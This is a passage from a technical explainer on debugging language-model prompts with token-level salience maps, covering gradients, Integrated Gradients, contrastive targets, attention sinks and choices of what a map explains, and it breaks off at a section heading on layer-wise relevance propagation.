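# Debugging Language Model Prompts with Token-Level Salience

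## Prompts, tokens and salience maps

Developers who build on a large language model steer it mainly through a prompt, the text the model receives before it writes anything. The prompt for a customer-service assistant might contain two pages of instructions, half a dozen sample questions with good answers, several documents from a search engine and, finally, the customer's question. When the reply is wrong, the fault could lie anywhere in that text. Two instructions may conflict, or a sample answer may contain a mistake that the model copies.

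The usual way to find the fault is to change a sentence, run the model again and read the new reply. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes most practitioners as working with a black box whose only feedback is the reply. A wrong reply doesn't show which sentence caused it, and a long prompt can be edited in many ways. Even when an edit works, the developer may not know why. Google's guide *Prompt debugging with LIT*, last updated in January 2026, acknowledges that writing prompts is "as much art as it is science".

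A salience map gives a developer a place to start when debugging a prompt. It shows the prompt with a colour behind each word or piece of a word. A stronger colour represents more influence on the part of the reply that the developer has selected. To read the map, the developer needs to know roughly how a model turns a prompt into a reply and what the map counts as influence.

### How a language model writes

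A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens before a language model processes it. A token is the unit the model reads and writes, often a whole word and sometimes part of one. A long prompt can contain thousands of tokens. The model looks up an embedding for each token, which is a list of numbers that represents it, and uses these numbers in all further computation.

The model's output at each step is a prediction of the next token. Take an invented prompt: "The shop opens at nine on weekdays and at ten on Sundays. When does it open on Sunday?" Suppose the model has so far replied "It opens at". It now computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Say that "nine" gets a logit of 6, "ten" gets 5 and "noon" gets 2, and that all other candidates score too low to matter. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number *e*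 to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

$$p(\text{nine}) = \frac{e^{6}}{e^{6}+e^{5}+e^{2}} \approx 0.72$$

"Ten" has a probability of about 0.27 and "noon" about 0.01. The software picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. Here it picks "nine", and the reply is wrong.

The model then adds the new token to the text and runs again on the longer text. Everything that it has written so far, the generated prefix, thus becomes input for the next step, alongside the prompt. For a prompt $x$ and a reply of tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_T$, the probability of the whole reply is the product of the steps:

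$$p(y_1, \ldots, y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Software usually works with the logarithms of these probabilities, the log-probabilities, because they add up where the probabilities multiply.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, contrasts generative models with classifiers, which sort inputs into categories and so have a single output to explain. A generated token is an output at one step and an input at every later step, so a developer has to choose what a map should explain before computing it. The tokens already generated can also influence the next token more than the prompt does. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, trained a small network to repeat the sentence it had just read and tracked what influenced each word. Early words depended on the matching region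 of the input. But when the network produced "boring", near the end of a sentence about a film's plot, the words "plot" and "is" that it had just written had more influence than the word "boring" in the input.

### Gradients

Many salience methods start from slopes. In a calculation that turns many numbers into one, the slope for an input is the change in the output divided by a tiny change in that input, with the other inputs held fixed. The gradient is the list of slopes for all the inputs. In a language model, the inputs are the numbers in the embeddings, because a word itself can't be changed by a tiny amount, and the output might be the logit of "nine". If adding 0.01 to one number in an embedding adds 0.03 to that logit, the slope is 3. Backpropagation finds all the slopes in one backward pass through the model, however many tokens the prompt has. Training uses the same procedure to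 work out how to adjust the model's parameters, whereas computing a salience map leaves the parameters unchanged and uses the slopes for the input. A slope describes only what happens close to the present input, so it may be a poor guide to what would happen if the word were removed.

### Scores, maps and three kinds of influence

A salience score measures how much one input token influenced a chosen output, called the target. Many papers call this an attribution score. In the shop example, the target is the wrong word "nine", and a method might return the following invented scores for its logit, with all other tokens near zero.

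| Token | Where it stands | Salience score |
|---|---|---|
| nine | opening hours | +2.4 |
| weekdays | opening hours | +0.5 |
| ten | opening hours | −0.9 |
| Sundays | opening hours | −0.6 |
| Sunday | question | −0.1 |
| at | generated prefix | +0.3 |

A positive score means that the token pushed the model towards "nine", and a negative score means that it pushed the model away. Colouring each token by its score produces a salience map, or heat map. Here the first "nine" would be strongly coloured, while "Sunday" in the question would be pale because the day the customer asked about hardly affected the answer. The developer might then edit the prompt to list the opening hours day by day, and run the model again to see whether that helps.

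The table does not show what +2.4 measures, and researchers use "influence" in at least three senses. Sensitivity is how much the output would change if the token's embedding changed very slightly. Share of the credit is how much of the difference between the output for the real prompt and the output for a neutral input, the baseline, is attributed to the token. Effect of removal is how much the output changes when someone deletes, masks or replaces the token.

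These can rank the same inputs in opposite orders. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with two investments and a formula for the capital they yield after ten years:

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

The second investment has the higher sensitivity, since each extra dollar in it yields $10, compared with $1.05 for the first. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first supplied $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second $10,000, so the first made the larger contribution. Sensitivity helps an investor decide where to put the next dollar, while contribution explains where the final capital came from. The two also have different units, as *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out. Sensitivity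 is measured in units of output per unit of input, and contribution in units of output.

In the investment formula, withdrawing an investment lowers the result by exactly the amount credited to it. Ancona and colleagues proved that several credit methods and a simple removal method give identical scores whenever a model behaves linearly, as this formula does, but language models generally don't. Suppose a prompt contains "Answer in French" twice, and either sentence alone is enough to push the score for a French reply to its ceiling. Deleting one has no effect because the other keeps the score there. The sensitivity to each sentence is also zero, since the score is already at its ceiling. A method that divides the credit evenly would give each sentence half. A developer who only tried removing one sentence at a time would wrongly conclude that neither instruction mattered, even though deleting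 both would lower the score.

None of the three senses is the correct one in general. Removal is perhaps closest to how people ordinarily reason about causes. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) find 26 existing methods based on removal and trace the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which one takes away a suspected cause and sees whether the effect disappears. Removal is also something a developer can do to a prompt. However, it takes more computation than a gradient, because each removal requires another run of the model, while a gradient covers all the tokens at once.

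### From image classifiers to long prompts

Gradient-based salience maps came to language from computer vision. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took a network that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories and computed the slope of a category's score with respect to each pixel. Bright spots in the resulting map marked the pixels where a small change would affect the score most. To test whether those spots fell on the object, the researchers used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a public competition. Their method missed on 46.4% of the test images. The winner missed on 29.9%, but unlike their method it had learned from marked object locations. The researchers' entry from the year before had also learned from marked locations, and it missed on 50.0%. The maps therefore contained real, if rough, information about where the object was. *Introduction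 to Computer Vision* (2026) still describes raw maps of this kind as noisy.

In 2015, Li and colleagues applied the idea to text, using words in place of pixels and taking slopes with respect to the embeddings. For the sentence "I hate the movie", three networks trained to judge sentiment all showed high salience on "hate". Given "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest of the three networks correctly judged the sentence very negative, but its map highlighted only the second clause. The network judged that clause positive on its own, so it must have relied on the first clause, which was nearly blank on the map. Li and colleagues attributed this mismatch to the slopes being only a rough approximation in a highly nonlinear model.

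By 2020 such maps were part of general-purpose software. *The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) describes a browser-based toolkit from Google Research for inspecting language models, and tries it on a classifier of film reviews. The classifier had correctly judged all 56 test reviews containing "not", and the team wanted to know whether it really handled negation. On the negative review "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie", the salience maps highlighted "not" and "ultimate". The classifier's verdict became strongly positive when the team removed "not", and mildly positive when they instead replaced "ultimate" with "worst". The team used the maps to guess which words mattered and the edits to test that guess, an approach that suits prompts equally well.

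A film review classifier takes one sentence and returns one label. In 2024 Tenney and colleagues added a module called Sequence Salience to the toolkit, since renamed the Learning Interpretability Tool, to handle prompts of many paragraphs and replies of any length. Later work deals with models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *DeltaTrace* (2026) keeps a stored response fixed, including its reasoning, and masks chosen tokens in the prompt. It then divides the resulting change in the response's score among those tokens, giving each a positive or negative share.

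### Which models a developer can look inside

Computing a gradient requires the model's weights, the numbers set in training. Developers can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on hardware they control and read every internal number. The Sequence Salience module came with ready-made support for the open-weight families Gemma, Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-2. The weights of closed models, including the strongest from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, stay on the companies' servers. Developers send these models a prompt through an interface and get text back.

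Sometimes the interface also returns probabilities. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide the company has since archived, describes how developers could request the log-probability of each output token and of up to five of the most likely tokens at each position. Access has been less consistent for newer models. Users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum from early 2026, could still get log-probabilities from several GPT-5 models with reasoning switched off, though requests for alternative tokens often caused a server error. With reasoning on, requests were expected to be refused with the message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". According to a user in another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, this had been the case since o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

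For closed models, removing parts of the prompt is the only remaining method. If log-probabilities are available, a developer can delete a sentence from the shop prompt and see whether the probability of "nine" falls from 0.72 to 0.60 or to 0.05, as long as the interface still reports that token. Without log-probabilities, the developer can only check whether the wording of the reply changed, and it may stay the same even when the probability drops sharply.

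In late 2026, a developer who works with open-weight models instead is using models that are months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each leading open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that closed-model companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla estimates a lag of about 4.4 months.

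Hardware is a larger obstacle than those figures suggest. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla measured the gap on models that others host, and a hosted open-weight model gives its user no more access to gradients than a closed one. The weights of Kimi K3, an earlier model in the Kimi series, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for running it lists 64 or more accelerator chips. The best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of the index Mozilla used, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Backpropagation needs even more memory than ordinary use because the software has to keep intermediate results for the backward pass.

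Many developers who want gradients will therefore compute them on a smaller model than the one their product uses. The resulting salience map describes the smaller model, and two models can give the same wrong answer for different reasons. A sentence with high salience in the smaller model may not have caused the error in the product's model, so the developer still has to test edits to the prompt on the product's model.

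## Choosing what the map explains

Suppose the developer of the shop assistant asks which tokens caused the wrong answer "nine". To compute a map, the developer also has to choose whether to explain that single word or the whole reply, whether to use a logit or a probability, and whether tokens that the model wrote itself can receive a score. Different settings produce different maps of the same reply, and the colours don't show which settings the developer chose.

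Nguyen calls a full set of these settings an Attribution Contract. It has five parts:

- the attributed quantity, which is the number to explain, such as the logit or log-probability of "nine"
- what stays fixed while the method varies the rest of the input
- the target, which may be one token, a phrase or the whole reply
- the generation process, usually one token after another
- the tokens eligible for a score, such as the prompt alone or the prompt and the generated prefix

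A fixed token stays in the input, and the model still uses it to make its prediction. The token gets no score, though, because the method doesn't vary it.

### One translation, three maps

In Nguyen's example, a model receives the prompt "Translate to French: 'The dog is black.'" and writes "Le chien est noir." Three settings produce three different maps, even though the model, prompt, reply and salience method stay the same.

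| Setting | Target | Attributed quantity | Stays fixed | Eligible tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | noir | its log-probability | nothing | prompt and generated prefix |
| Prompt-only | noir | its log-probability | Le chien est | prompt |
| Whole-span | Le chien est noir | sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens | Le chien est noir | prompt |

In the next-token setting, the highest scores fall on "Le chien est", which is correct because those three words narrow down what can come next. In the prompt-only setting, the scores concentrate on "black", the English word that "noir" translates. The whole-span setting makes every French word part of the target, so "dog" can get a score for its effect on "chien".

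Which map is useful depends on the fault. A developer whose model translated "black" as "blanc" would want the prompt-only map. If the model kept repeating a phrase, the next-token map would be more helpful, since the repetition is probably caused by what the model has already written.

In the prompt-only setting, the scores divide up only what the prompt adds once the prefix is in place, so they miss the prompt's indirect influence through earlier generated tokens. If "dog" led the model to write "chien", and "chien" then made "noir" more likely, the map for "noir" leaves out that effect of "dog". *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) criticises existing prompt maps for this omission and traces influence back through the generated tokens instead.

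The generation process matters because some models don't write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with blank positions and fills them in over many steps. If it completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", a developer could ask which prompt words led to "Paris", or at which step the model settled on it. Answering the second question means scoring steps instead of tokens. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026) combines the two by computing a separate map of the prompt at each step. Its baseline masks the prompt and keeps the text generated so far fixed.

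### The self-attribution fallacy

Nguyen describes a developer whose model summarised a document and added a fact that isn't in it. The developer computes a salience map for the invented word, with the document and the partly written summary as input. Most of the colour falls on the summary's preceding words and little on the document. The developer might naturally conclude that the document had nothing to do with the error.

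That conclusion doesn't follow, because the developer used the next-token setting. The map shows which tokens helped to predict the invented word, and the preceding words nearly always help. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for treating such a map as evidence of how the prompt influenced the reply. To find out what the document contributed, the developer has to keep the summary's earlier words fixed and score only the document's tokens.

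The two readings lead to different repairs. If the model's own words caused the problem, the developer would change how the software picks tokens, for example by making the choice less random. The document-only map might instead highlight a sentence that the model misread, which the developer could clarify or remove. The mistake is easy to make with common software because, according to Nguyen, the toolkits Inseq and Captum typically explain the next token and let the prefix receive scores.

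When a sentence in the prompt causes a model to invent a fact, that sentence won't support the fact. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes contributive attribution, which looks for the passages that led a model to make a statement, from corroborative attribution, which looks for passages that support it. When a model misreads a fact, a search for support may find nothing, while a search for causes should find the misread passage. If the model relied on something it learned in training, no passage should score highly.

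### How far the settings change the scores

To measure the effect of these choices, Nguyen used OLMoE-1B-7B, an open-weight model that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The model answered 120 questions from a public dataset in at most 16 tokens each, always picking the most probable token. Nguyen computed the maps with Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients at many points between a baseline and the real input, and attributed the logit of each token in the answer.

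When every token could receive a score, the model's own earlier words accounted for 29% of the total salience, measured in absolute values. That was more than the question's 25%, even though the answers were short. The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, accounted for 10%. The other 36% went to template tokens, the markers that software adds to show where each message begins and ends.

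Nguyen then changed one setting at a time and compared the rankings of the prompt tokens by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Change | Rank correlation | Share of top five tokens in common |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix eligible or fixed | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Logit or probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Logit or log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Log-probability or probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

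Fixing the prefix thus did more than remove its scores from the map. Nearly half of the top five prompt tokens changed as well.

It may seem odd that a logit and a log-probability for the same token give different rankings. The log-probability also depends on the logits of all the other candidates:

$$\log p(\text{nine}) = z_{\text{nine}} - \log \sum_{v} e^{z_v}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of candidate $v$. In the shop example, "nine", "ten" and "noon" had logits of 6, 5 and 2. If the word "opens" raises the logits of both "nine" and "ten" by 1, a map of the logit for "nine" gives "opens" a score of 1. But the probability of "nine" rises only from 0.72 to 0.73, and its logarithm rises by less than 0.01, so "opens" is almost blank on a map of the log-probability.

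The gap between probability and log-probability, the largest in the table, is probably more specific to the method. At any one input, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by the probability, which rescales all the scores equally and keeps their order the same. Integrated Gradients combines gradients from many inputs with different probabilities, so the order can change. A developer who removes tokens one at a time would get the same ranking either way, because the removal that lowers the probability most also lowers its logarithm most.

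These results come from one salience method and one model. The 16-token limit matters most for the 29% figure, since a long reply has a much longer prefix that also receives part of the scores. Integrated Gradients scores should add up to the change in the logit between the baseline and the real input, but on OLMoE they often fell well short, so the percentages are approximate. The experiment shows that the settings can reorder a map substantially, but not how large the effect is elsewhere. Nguyen leaves the choice of setting to whoever is asking the question.

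### Attention sinks

Much of the 36% on template tokens went to the text's opening marker, a single token that carries no information about the question. Its high score is related to attention, the mechanism by which a model combines information from different tokens. At each layer, the model updates its internal numbers for a token using a weighted average of information from that token and earlier ones, with weights that must add up to 1.

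Often no earlier token is relevant, but the model must still assign all its attention weight. The weight tends to collect on a few uninformative tokens, which researchers call attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 200 studies, describes this as a widely discussed explanation for sinks. In Llama and other common models, the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of attention heads, the parallel units that each compute their own weights. Delimiters and words with little meaning can also become sinks.

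A developer therefore can't just ignore the first token and trust the rest of the map. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) examines 11 model families and finds other attention sinks, which arise mainly in the middle layers. They draw less attention than the first token but still a significant amount. A bright patch on a line break or a full stop may be one of these sinks.

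The high scores are accurate, because models do depend on their sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes an experiment with a model that kept only recent tokens in memory. Its predictions became drastically worse as soon as the first few tokens dropped out, and keeping four of them restored its performance. But a developer can't correct a wrong answer by rewording a marker.

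One remedy is to leave such tokens out of the colouring. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows special tokens in grey and scales the colours to the strongest remaining token. The method in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) lets the user exclude template text from the start.

Leaving sinks out can also hide useful evidence. In one mathematics problem that Tan and colleagues examined, the wrong answer drew overwhelmingly on the opening marker and hardly at all on the reasoning in the text. They took this as a sign of built-in bias in the model. If the marker were greyed out and the colours rescaled, a few weak tokens would look important. It helps to report the hidden tokens' share of the total.

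### Why this word and not that one

A developer looking at the reply "nine" usually has a narrower question than why the model wrote it. The developer wants to know why it wrote "nine" when it should have written "ten". Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, introduced salience maps for language models that address this directly. They replace the score of one token with a contrastive target, the difference between the scores of the token produced, $a$, and an alternative, $b$:

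$$\Delta(x) = z_a(x) - z_b(x)$$

Any method that can explain a logit can explain this difference. If the method removes token $i$ from the input $x$, leaving $x_{\neg i}$, the salience score is

$$S_i = \Delta(x) - \Delta(x_{\neg i})$$

A positive score means that token $i$ favours $a$ over $b$. A token that raises both logits equally gets zero.

Yin and Neubig illustrate this with GPT-2's prediction of "barking" after "Can you stop the dog from". Ordinary maps usually give the highest score to the word just before the target, here "from". That word explains why a verb ending in "-ing" follows, but not why the verb is "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking". The contrastive map removes the grammatical evidence that the verbs share, so it highlights "dog" when the alternative is "crying" and "stop" when the alternative is "walking".

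The same thing happens in the shop example. The table repeats the invented scores for "nine" from the previous section and adds invented ones for "ten".

| Token | Score for "nine" | Score for "ten" | Score for "nine" over "ten" |
|---|---|---|---|
| nine (opening hours) | +2.4 | −0.7 | +3.1 |
| weekdays | +0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| ten (opening hours) | −0.9 | +1.2 | −2.1 |
| Sundays | −0.6 | +0.1 | −0.7 |
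| Sunday (question) | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| at (generated prefix) | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.0 |

The word "at" disappears from the map because it makes a time of day likely without favouring either of the two times. "Sunday" stays near zero, although it should have determined the time.

Subtracting one map from another like this is legitimate for Integrated Gradients, as Aswal and Hudelot point out, provided that both maps use the same baseline. It also works for removal. It fails for methods that score a token by the size of its gradient, because the size of a difference isn't the difference of the sizes. A contrastive target also settles the choice between logits and log-probabilities. The sum over all candidates cancels out, so the difference is the same in both:

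$$z_a - z_b = \log p(a) - \log p(b)$$

Yin and Neubig tested whether contrastive maps find the right evidence, using pairs of sentences in which grammar determines the correct word. In "Katherine can't help herself", for example, the evidence for "herself" over "himself" is "Katherine". On GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-Neo, contrastive maps matched the known evidence better overall than ordinary maps, which didn't always do better than random scores. The advantage was usually larger when the evidence was further from the target. This is encouraging for long prompts, but the test sentences were short and the models are now old.

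Tan and colleagues applied the idea to mistakes on current benchmarks. One prompt asked for a Japanese travel itinerary in Shakespearean style and forbade commas. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma. The researchers contrasted the comma with "and". In the small model, the word "commas" in the instruction did not count against the comma as it should have, though it clearly did in the 4-billion-parameter version. The map showed that the instruction had too little influence, which a developer would miss by looking only for the brightest words.

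Finding a suitable alternative can be difficult because many wrong answers can't be corrected by replacing a single token. Tan and colleagues looked for the first token at which each reply went wrong, and accepted an alternative only if swapping it in put the model back on course for a correct answer. They also required a logit difference of more than 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as probable as the alternative. The share of failures that met all the conditions was 17% on a benchmark of agent tasks, about 20% on instruction following and on coding, and 41% on mathematics.

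The requirement may be stricter than necessary. For each of 12 failures, the researchers tried three other alternatives, and on average 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favoured the error stayed the same. But an alternative the model was never likely to produce could result in a misleading map. For example, contrasting "nine" with "noon" would do little to explain why the assistant confused Sundays with weekdays.

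### Scoring the old answer or writing a new one

When the target is a whole reply, one way to measure the effect of removing part of the prompt is to compute how probable the original reply is given the changed prompt. Cohen-Wang and colleagues do this, and to explain a single sentence, they score only that sentence, keeping the reply before it fixed. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, also score the original reply, but instead of deleting a token, they average over the tokens that could have appeared in its position.

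The other way is to let the model write a new reply and compare it with the old one. This is the only option for closed models that return just text. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested several measures of similarity between the two replies and found that these gave clearly different rankings from the original reply's log-probability. They recommend using log-probabilities when available, because the rankings based on them also did well when judged by the other measures. The best substitute in their tests was BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in the two texts.

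The two measurements can disagree about a simple edit. Suppose the developer deletes the weekday hours and the assistant now writes "On Sundays we open at nine" instead of "It opens at nine". The probability of the original wording has fallen, perhaps sharply, but the customer still gets the same wrong time. Replies can also vary between runs when the software draws tokens at random, so a developer who compares new replies needs to rule out chance by repeating the run or always taking the most probable token.

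*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports both measurements for the same removals, but for Nguyen they serve different purposes. Testing a whole-span map requires rescoring the original reply, because the map divides that reply's probability among the prompt tokens. A developer checking whether an edit has fixed the assistant needs the new reply, because that is what the next customer will read.

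## Salience computed inside the model: gradients, relevance and attention

Once the developer has chosen a target and an attributed quantity, a salience method scores each eligible token. With an open-weight model, it can compute the scores from numbers inside the model. Most such methods start from gradients. Others divide up the output score layer by layer or use the model's attention weights.

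### Gradient norm and gradient times input

The gradient norm is the simplest of these scores. The developer runs the model on the prompt and the reply so far, picks the attributed quantity $f$, say the logit of "nine", and runs backpropagation from it. Each token $t$ now has a list of slopes, one for every number in its embedding $e_t$. The score is the length of that list, which is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes:

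$$S_t = \lVert \nabla_{e_t} f \rVert$$

A length can't be negative, so the map doesn't show whether a token pushed the model towards "nine" or away from it. Gradient times input keeps the sign. It multiplies each slope by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products:

$$S_t = \nabla_{e_t} f \cdot e_t$$

The two scores can rank the same inputs differently. For example, $f = 3a + b$ gives an output of 2.3 when $a = 0.1$ and $b = 2$.

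| Input | Value | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| b | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The gradient ranks $a$ first because it measures sensitivity, while gradient times input ranks $b$ first because it measures contribution, as in the example of the two investments. For a linear function like this one, the gradient-times-input scores add up exactly to the output. Language models aren't linear, and *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that gradient-based scores for these models explain the slopes of the logit, not the logit itself.

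Both methods need one forward pass and one backward pass. Tenney and colleagues chose them for Sequence Salience because an interactive tool has to respond quickly. The tool feeds the existing reply back into the model and computes gradients for the tokens the developer selected, so the reply stays the same while the developer explores it.

The typical failure of both methods is saturation. Take $f = \min(x, 1)$, which rises until $x$ reaches 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is 0, so the gradient norm and gradient times input are both 0, yet lowering $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. The repeated "Answer in French" is an example. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the same function to argue that gradients can't measure credit. If the real input differs from the baseline in only one place and the output changes, they want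 that place to get a nonzero score.

Gradients in deep networks are also noisy, because the slope can differ greatly between nearby inputs. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) attributes the poor results of gradient times input on large models to this noise.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to see past flat regions. The method takes slopes at many points on a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$, averages them, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

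$$S_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $i$ indexes the numbers in an embedding, and a token's score is the sum of the scores of its numbers. For $\min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$ with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, the full change in the output. The repeated French instruction also gets sensible scores. If each sentence contributes 1 towards a ceiling of 1, the path reaches the ceiling halfway along, and each sentence gets 0.5.

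Software can't compute slopes at infinitely many points, so it adds up the slopes at a fixed number of evenly spaced steps. With 5 steps, the score for $\min(x, 1)$ is 0.8, and with 25 steps it is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to get within 5% of the right total, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. Every step needs a forward and backward pass, so a map with 25 steps takes 25 times as much computation as a plain gradient.

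The right total is known in advance, thanks to the property called completeness:

$$\sum_i S_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

The invented scores for "nine" in the shop example add up to 1.6. If Integrated Gradients had produced them, the logit of "nine" would be 6 with the real prompt and 4.4 with the baseline. If the scores don't add up to the change in the logit, as completeness requires, the developer may have used too few steps.

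Attributions can add up to the correct total and still divide the credit questionably. Suppose the output is $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the line from the baseline to the input. Another method switches on the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the results, which gives each input half the credit. Both divisions add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is "somewhat subjective". In a prompt, the two inputs might be an instruction and a document that the model needs together.

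Many paths from baseline to input satisfy completeness, but Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only the straight line always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Later researchers found counterexamples to their claims that the method is unique. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four corrected sets of conditions, each of which singles out Integrated Gradients within a class of methods. One set consists of completeness, linearity (the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their scores), zero credit for inputs that the model ignores, and a condition on symmetric inputs. These proofs help a developer only if the conditions match what the developer wants from the map.

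### Baselines and the path between embeddings

Integrated Gradients explains only what changes between the baseline and the real input. For $f = 3a + b$ with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 2$, a baseline of zero for both inputs gives $a$ a score of 0.3 and $b$ a score of 2. If the baseline already has $b = 2$, then $b$ scores 0 and $a$ still scores 0.3. Both sets of scores are complete because each adds up to the difference in $f$ between the input and the baseline, which is 2.3 for the first baseline and 0.3 for the second.

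Developers can use the baseline to choose which tokens receive a score. Nguyen held the generated prefix fixed by keeping its real embeddings in the baseline. Those tokens did not change along the path, so their scores were exactly zero. Sundararajan and colleagues did something similar for their translation network, setting every embedding in the baseline to zero except those of the start and end markers. Keeping the real embedding of an attention sink at the start of a prompt would likewise prevent it from receiving a large share of the salience.

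The baseline for the other tokens is harder to choose. For a photograph, a black image is a natural choice, and a network could really receive one. The usual choice for text is an embedding of all zeros, which corresponds to no token. Sundararajan and colleagues defend it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so a zero embedding represents no importance. They also advise checking that the model's score is close to zero at the baseline. Arras and colleagues left Integrated Gradients out of their comparison partly because a developer who doesn't know the correct map has no basis for choosing the baseline. Studies in computer vision had shown that this choice can greatly affect a map's quality.

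The points between the baseline and the real prompt raise a similar difficulty. Halfway along the path, every number in the embedding of "nine" has half its normal value, and no token in the vocabulary has that embedding. All the other tokens that vary are halfway too, so the model receives a prompt unlike anything in its training. Integrated Gradients gives the slopes at such points the same weight as the slopes near the real prompt, so part of a score may reflect how the model treats input that no user could type. Nguyen mentions two variants, Discretized Integrated Gradients and Sequential Integrated Gradients, that take other paths and produce different scores.

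### When the scores don't add up

Completeness holds when the output changes smoothly, or nearly so, along the path, but fails if the output jumps. For example, a function that is 0 while $x$ is below 1 and then switches to 1 has zero slope on both sides of the jump. Integrated Gradients therefore gives $x$ a score of 0, however many steps it uses, although $x$ caused the whole change.

Mixture-of-experts models contain switches of this kind. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a router scores many small sub-networks, called experts, then sends the token to the few with the highest scores and sets how much weight each one gets. As the embeddings move from the baseline to the real prompt, the weights change smoothly, but one expert can suddenly replace another.

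Nguyen measured the effect on OLMoE-1B-7B with 60 questions, using the residual, which is the gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in the logit, as a percentage of that change. When the router could choose experts again at every step, the median residual was 56% at 20 steps, 121% at 50 and 47% at 200. The residual can exceed 100% because the scores can overshoot. When Nguyen kept the experts chosen for the real prompt and let only the weights vary, the median fell steadily from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200. Freezing the choice of experts gave a lower residual on all 60 questions at 50 steps and on 57 at 200.

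A bug is an unlikely explanation, since the same code gave almost exact results on a linear model. Nguyen saw a similar pattern in brief trials with two other mixture-of-experts models, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Mixtral-8x7B. However, a map computed with the experts frozen leaves out any influence a prompt word had by sending a later token to a different expert.

The residual can be large even without expert routing. A diffusion language model with no routing still had a residual of 18% after 256 steps, and an instruction-trained version had a residual of 13% after 2,048. The 20 to 300 steps that were enough for 2017 networks may therefore be too few for current language models.

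Ranking tokens by their scores can be useful even when the total is wrong. On OLMoE, removing tokens in order of their scores lowered the target's logit faster than removing them in random order for 91% of the targets. The size of the residual was only weakly related to how well the ranking worked. A developer can still use such a map to decide which sentence to edit first, but shouldn't read much into a claim that one sentence supplied 40% of the logit.

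### Layer-wise relevance propagation

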